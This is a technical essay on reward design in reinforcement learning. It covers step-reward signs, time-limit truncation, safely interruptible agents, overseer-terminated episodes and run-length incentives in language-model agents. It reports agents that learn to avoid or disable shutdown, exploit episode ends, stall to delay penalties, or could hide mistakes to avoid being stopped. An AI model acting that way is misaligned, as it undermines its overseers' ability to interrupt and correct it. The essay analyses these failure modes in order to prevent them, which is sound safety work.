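Without demonstrations, a designer can choose the sign of the step rewards according to what an ending means in the task. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, build this choice into a method that learns rewards from comparisons. A judge picks the better of two simulated flights. From many such comparisons, the method estimates each flight's return, then fits a decision tree that uses simple rules about quantities such as altitude to assign a reward to every step.

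Comparisons reveal only the differences between returns. If one flight should score 10 more than another, returns of 10 and 0 fit the judgments as well as 0 and −10 do. Bewley and colleagues therefore require either the lowest or the highest return to be zero, which gives all the rewards the same sign.

The choice doesn't affect how well the returns explain the comparisons, but it can affect what an agent learns. Suppose one flight lands in 10 steps, another circles for 50 steps without landing, and the judge's choices put the first flight's return 10 above the second's. Suppose the tree also separates the two flights completely. If the lowest return is set to zero, each step of the landing flight gets a reward of 1 and each step of circling gets 0. An agent could then collect 50 by lingering on the approach for 50 steps, but only 10 by landing promptly. If the highest return is set to zero,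 each step of the approach gets 0 and each step of circling gets -0.2, so the agent gains nothing by lingering.

Of the three flying tasks in the study, only landing has a condition that can end the episode early. Ending early generally means success, so Bewley and colleagues chose negative rewards for that task. The other two tasks, following and chasing a second aircraft, have a fixed length. For these they used positive rewards, which they found somewhat easier to interpret, though they call the choice arbitrary. Using only one sign within each task also means that a reader does not have to weigh a smaller gain against a larger loss.

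Their reasoning suggests that step rewards should be negative when ending the episode means success, positive when it means failure, and either when the agent can't affect the episode's length. Wang and Li's control tasks fit this rule, since the never-negative formula worked best where a fall ended the episode.

The rule doesn't specify how large the rewards should be, and in the running example an agent with a reward of −3 leaves before it has achieved anything. The rule also fails when some endings are good and others are bad, because negative step rewards can make a quick crash better than a slow landing. Rewards that can take either sign, like the neutral formula of Jena and colleagues, help in some of these tasks. An agent with two kinds of reward may also need a separate rule for endings for each, which is why Burda and colleagues kept separate value heads for points and novelty.

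### Time limits that look like deaths

Many training episodes end only because they reach a time limit. If the code treats this cutoff as a terminal state, the agent learns the wrong value for continuing.

A task with a single state shows the size of the error. The agent earns 1 per step for ever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. During training, the environment restarts after T steps, and the code treats each restart as a true end. The agent can't see the clock, so it learns as if every step carried a 1/T chance of death. Its estimate settles at

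value = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − 1/T)).

| How the code treats the limit | Value at +1 per step | Value at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Death after 50 steps | 33.6 | −33.6 |
| Death after 200 steps | 66.9 | −66.9 |
| Death after 1,000 steps | 91.0 | −91.0 |
| Truncation at any length | 100 | −100 |

Misreading a time limit as a true ending pulls every value towards zero. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent receiving +1 per step would accept a reward of 50 to stop, although continuing is worth 100. The agent receiving −1 per step would continue rather than take a penalty of 50 for stopping, and so end up with −100. The mistake therefore weakens both survival bias and termination bias, but only because the agent ignores a future that the designer may want it to plan for.

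*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. Some limits are part of the task, as in a match of fixed length. Reaching one is a true end, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. Other limits exist only to give the agent a variety of starting points, and the code should treat reaching one as truncation.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" tests two ways of handling time limits in a small grid where one corner pays 50 and the opposite corner pays 20. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and episodes last at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a true ending but didn't know how much time was left always headed for the nearer corner, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that knew how much time was left went for the nearer corner when it could reach it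 and otherwise stood still. An agent that treated the limit as truncation went for the corner that pays 50.

The agents behave differently because they value the same moves differently. All of them value a cell next to the 50 corner at 49 if there is time to move. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, the agent without a clock values cells two, three, four and five moves from that corner at about 31, 20, 12 and 7. When it is next to the 20 corner, where moving in is worth 19, it therefore has no reason to walk five moves to the 50 corner. An agent that treats the time limit as truncation values that walk at about 43.

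The correction also helped in tasks with no natural end. Pardo and colleagues used it to train the one-legged Hopper robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. After training in 50-step episodes, an agent trained with the correction did far better in 1,000-step tests than one trained without it.

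An agent that can see how much time is left may learn to exploit the end of the episode. In one example, an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but each later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, because the episode ends before the penalties begin. Similarly, when the simulated robot Hopper could see that an episode would end after 300 steps, it threw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, in a pose that would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. A designer should therefore avoid declaring a true end where the consequences of the agent's actions would continue.

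In the same experiments, a Hopper agent with no clock and no discounting clearly showed survival bias by learning to stay where it was and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

Confusing the two kinds of ending used to be common. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, reports in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a popular algorithm handled time limits correctly. When the developers split the done flag in two, they deliberately made the change incompatible with old programs, which would otherwise have kept running and ignored the new information without warning.

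The designer has to decide which endings are part of the task, because the termination and truncation flags only record that decision. The Farama Foundation treats a robot leaving the permitted area as truncation when the boundary is a physical restriction outside the task. That is reasonable if the boundary only protects the equipment, but if the robot is supposed to learn to stay inside, leaving has to reduce its return.

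Pardo and colleagues argue that their correction is valid for any early stop that does not come from the environment, which would include an off switch. If the code marks a shutdown as truncation, the algorithm estimates the value of the last state as though the agent were going to continue, so the stop itself brings neither gain nor loss. This works only if the estimate for that state is reliable. If people always stop a robot in the same spot, it never experiences what would have followed, and its estimate for that spot could be almost anything.

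### When a person stops the agent

Marking a human stop as truncation is similar to an older proposal in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for fetching boxes is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though the interruptions were not meant to discourage it from fetching boxes.

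"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't appear to be part of the task. When someone presses a button to interrupt the agent, another policy takes over, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the edge". A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This rules out learning to seek or avoid interruptions.

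Their proof that this can reduce reward uses two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, a discounted total of 1.8, or move between the two states for 1 per step, a total of 2. But in the second state, an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. If the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, the total for moving is less than 1.75. An agent that maximises its actual return therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it, while a safely interruptible agent keeps visiting the second state and gets less reward.

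Q-learning meets the definition because it ignores overrides, and Sarsa meets it after a simple modification. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a program could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being stopped.

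Some of the guarantee's conditions matter a good deal for shutdown. The agent must keep exploring, which it can't do if people always interrupt it in the same place, so during learning it obeys the button with a probability that starts below 1 and gradually approaches 1. Under one of the schedules in the proof, the chance of ignoring the button at step t can be as high as 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A designer can avoid this by finishing the training before adding the button, but not if the agent has to keep learning while in use.

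The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks this assumption because the agent can't leave the off state. The theorem therefore covers a robot that someone carries in from the rain and sends out again the next day, but not one that never runs again. It also doesn't cover methods that learn from the results of their own policy, such as A2C, which learned to disable the switch in the test by Leike and colleagues.

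Sometimes, though, an agent ought to learn from being stopped. A passenger who ends a ride because of bad driving is giving the driver information. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation as a Termination Markov Decision Process. An overseer silently adds up a cost for everything the agent does that the overseer dislikes. If the total so far is C, the chance of a stop at the next step is

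1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where b measures the overseer's patience. With b = 4 and a cost of 1 per offence, the chance is about 2% before any offence, 12% after two and 50% after four. Step rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after a stop the agent receives 0.

This method deliberately creates the conditions that usually produce survival bias. The agent loses future reward if it is stopped, so it has a reason to find out what the overseer dislikes. The method estimates the hidden costs from when the overseer did and didn't stop the agent, and discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that the agent will still be running.

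Tennenholtz and colleagues tested it in a driving game and in four miniature Atari games. In one version of the driving game, the simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins. In another, the stops came from a model trained on 512 examples of drives that five people had ended because of continual discomfort. The table gives the average reward, excluding any penalties.

| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human stops | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
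|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no allowance for stops | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learns the hidden costs | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

Learning the costs gave the best average in every column, though each figure comes from only five training runs and some gaps are small. A fixed penalty helped in some games but not others, perhaps because it applies only at the last step, while the overseer's annoyance built up over many steps.

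Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximising reward are "aligned", since an agent that survives longer collects more reward. That holds in their model because the agent can lower the chance of being stopped only by behaving in ways the overseer minds less. If an agent could also survive longer by hiding its mistakes or jamming the brake pedal, it would have the same incentive to do that. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing, which prolonged the game without improving its play.

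The two approaches suit different kinds of stops. The warehouse robot should learn nothing from a stop caused by rain, while the driver should learn from one caused by the passenger. A designer who uses stops as feedback therefore needs a separate shutdown method that the agent can't influence, and should leave those shutdowns out of the feedback.

### Rewards for longer and shorter runs in language-model agents

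Language-model agents that search the web or write code decide for themselves when they are finished, so the length of a run is under their control. Many training methods for them don't estimate the value of each state at all. They run the same task several times and compare the totals. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, train a research agent this way, with 16 runs per question. Each run gets a score called its advantage:

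advantage = its reward − average reward of the other runs

Training makes a run's actions more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Adding the same constant to every run's total reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels out when the advantage is calculated. But adding a constant for each tool call, such as a web search, does change the advantages, because some runs make more calls than others.

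Suppose two runs answer the same question. One makes 5 calls and its answer scores 0.80, and the other makes 20 calls and its answer scores 0.30. Their advantages are +0.50 and −0.50. A bonus of 0.05 per call raises the totals to 1.05 and 1.30. The advantages become −0.25 and +0.25, so training now reinforces the longer run with the worse answer.

A penalty of 0.05 per call has the opposite effect on hard questions. If two runs fail, one after 2 calls and the other after 20, their totals are −0.10 and −1.00, and training favours the run that gave up early. If a full answer scores 1 and takes 20 calls, persisting has a higher expected total than giving up after 2 calls only when the chance of success is above 90%.

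Recent systems avoid paying for steps as such. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted their search agent to keep trying new queries, but they expected an unconditional bonus for tool calls to encourage padding. Their bonus is therefore a share of the reward for the answer:

bonus = answer reward × min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15)

A wrong answer earns no bonus no matter how long the search took, and calls after the thirtieth add nothing. A fully correct answer is worth 0.9 with no calls and about 1.04 with thirty. A mostly correct answer is worth at most 0.78, so more searching can't make up for a worse grade. Nong and colleagues kept the bonus in all their main comparisons, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

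Tai and colleagues neither reward nor penalize a call in itself. They subtract 0.10 from failed runs that stop after fewer than three calls, to discourage giving up, and 0.10 for faults such as repeating the same search. They then raise any negative total to zero, which weakens the penalty for giving up. A completely wrong answer already scores zero, so the penalty can affect only failed runs that earned partial credit.

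Their agent's runs still grew longer, from an average of 14.3 tool calls at the start of training to 21.7 at the end, while the limit rose in stages from 25 turns to 75. This growth is weak evidence of survival bias, because the agent got no reward per call and its accuracy improved over the same period. Failed runs used more calls on average than successful ones throughout, as one would expect if hard questions take longer. Length alone is therefore not enough to diagnose the bias. A better check would be whether the agent keeps working after it has what it needs.

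The equivalent of a time limit here is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one run. Nong and colleagues trained one agent with a limit of 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and another with a limit of 64,000. The smaller limit cut off many runs before they reached an answer, so those runs earned no reward. The agent's responses then became much shorter, it used its tools less, and its reward fell almost to zero. In tests it gave a valid answer 67% of the time and had 23% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 99.9% and 60% for the agent with the larger limit.

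Among these studies, this is the clearest measured case of an agent stopping early because of how its training scored endings, and it involved no per-step penalty. Pardo and colleagues' correction can't be applied directly, because a method that compares whole runs doesn't estimate what a cut-off run would have gone on to earn. Leaving those runs out of training isn't a safe substitute, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. Nong and colleagues solved the problem mostly by giving the agent more room and deleting old search results from its view.

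Another approach is to reward only stopping, and to reward it less the later it comes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, use such a reward to decide how long a model should reason before each action. A small separate network checks the reasoning every 16 tokens and either waits or stops it. The network gets no reward for waiting, and for stopping at check t it gets γ^t if the model's action at that point would be the same as after reasoning in full, and 0 otherwise.

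The discount factor then determines how much a delay reduces the value of a reward. Waiting for n more checks is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a matching action by a factor of at least 1/γⁿ. For ten checks that factor is 1.22 at γ = 0.98, so a 60% chance would have to rise to about 73%. At γ = 0.995, a rise to 63% is enough. Qwen3.8-27B's measured behaviour on a simulated shopping site followed the same pattern.

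| Discount factor | Reasoning tokens per decision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 322 | 40.3% |
| 0.99 | 420 | 42.8% |
| 0.995 | 550 | 41.8% |
| No early stopping | 713 | 43.0% |

Oh and Lee apply this to the reasoning before a single action, but a designer could reward finishing a whole task in the same way. The final reward should not be negative. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 counts for only 0.37 if it arrives 100 steps later, so an agent that expects to fail would do best to stall.

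### The running example under each convention

The table applies these conventions to the running example, in which the agent can exit at once, walk five steps to a goal with a bonus of 10, or go round a loop for 50 steps. Each cell gives the agent's best course and the return it would expect to lose if someone shut it down at the start. Only the fifth row uses discounting.

| Convention | Step reward +0.5 | Step reward −0.5 | Step reward −3 |
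|---|---|---|---|
| Every ending worth 0 | loop, 25 | goal, 7.5 | exit, 0 |
| Step reward continues after any ending, up to step 50 | goal, 10 | goal, 10 | goal, 10 |
| End of the loop counts as truncation | loop, no finite limit | goal, 7.5 | exit, 0 |
| Step rewards count only if the agent reaches the goal | goal, 12.5 | goal, 7.5 | exit or loop, 0 |
| No step rewards, bonus discounted at 0.99 | goal, 9.6 | goal, 9.6 | goal, 9.6 |
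| Every ending worth 0, human stops left out of learning | loop, 0 | goal, 0 | exit, 0 |

Choosing the sign based on what the ending means would rule out the first column, since reaching the goal is a success, but it wouldn't reveal the problem with −3. Treating the end of the loop as truncation makes survival bias worse, because the agent's value estimate at +0.5 now assumes that the loop's rewards continue forever. If the loop really could continue, that estimate is correct, and the problem is the step reward.

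In the second row, the step reward no longer biases the agents' choice, and all three walk to the goal. But each would lose exactly 10, the bonus at the goal, if it were shut down. The agent at −3 would have chosen to leave under the default, so correcting its reward has given it a reason to avoid shutdown that it didn't have before.

Only the setup in the last row removes the loss from the agent's calculations, and it does so under conditions that a permanent shutdown doesn't meet. DReST is meant to achieve the same result by making the agent choose the length of its run at random, which makes it somewhat less useful. A designer could also keep the setup in the second row and add 10 to the value of being shut down. That would cancel the loss in this task, but any change in the bonus at the goal would make the values of shutting down and continuing unequal again.
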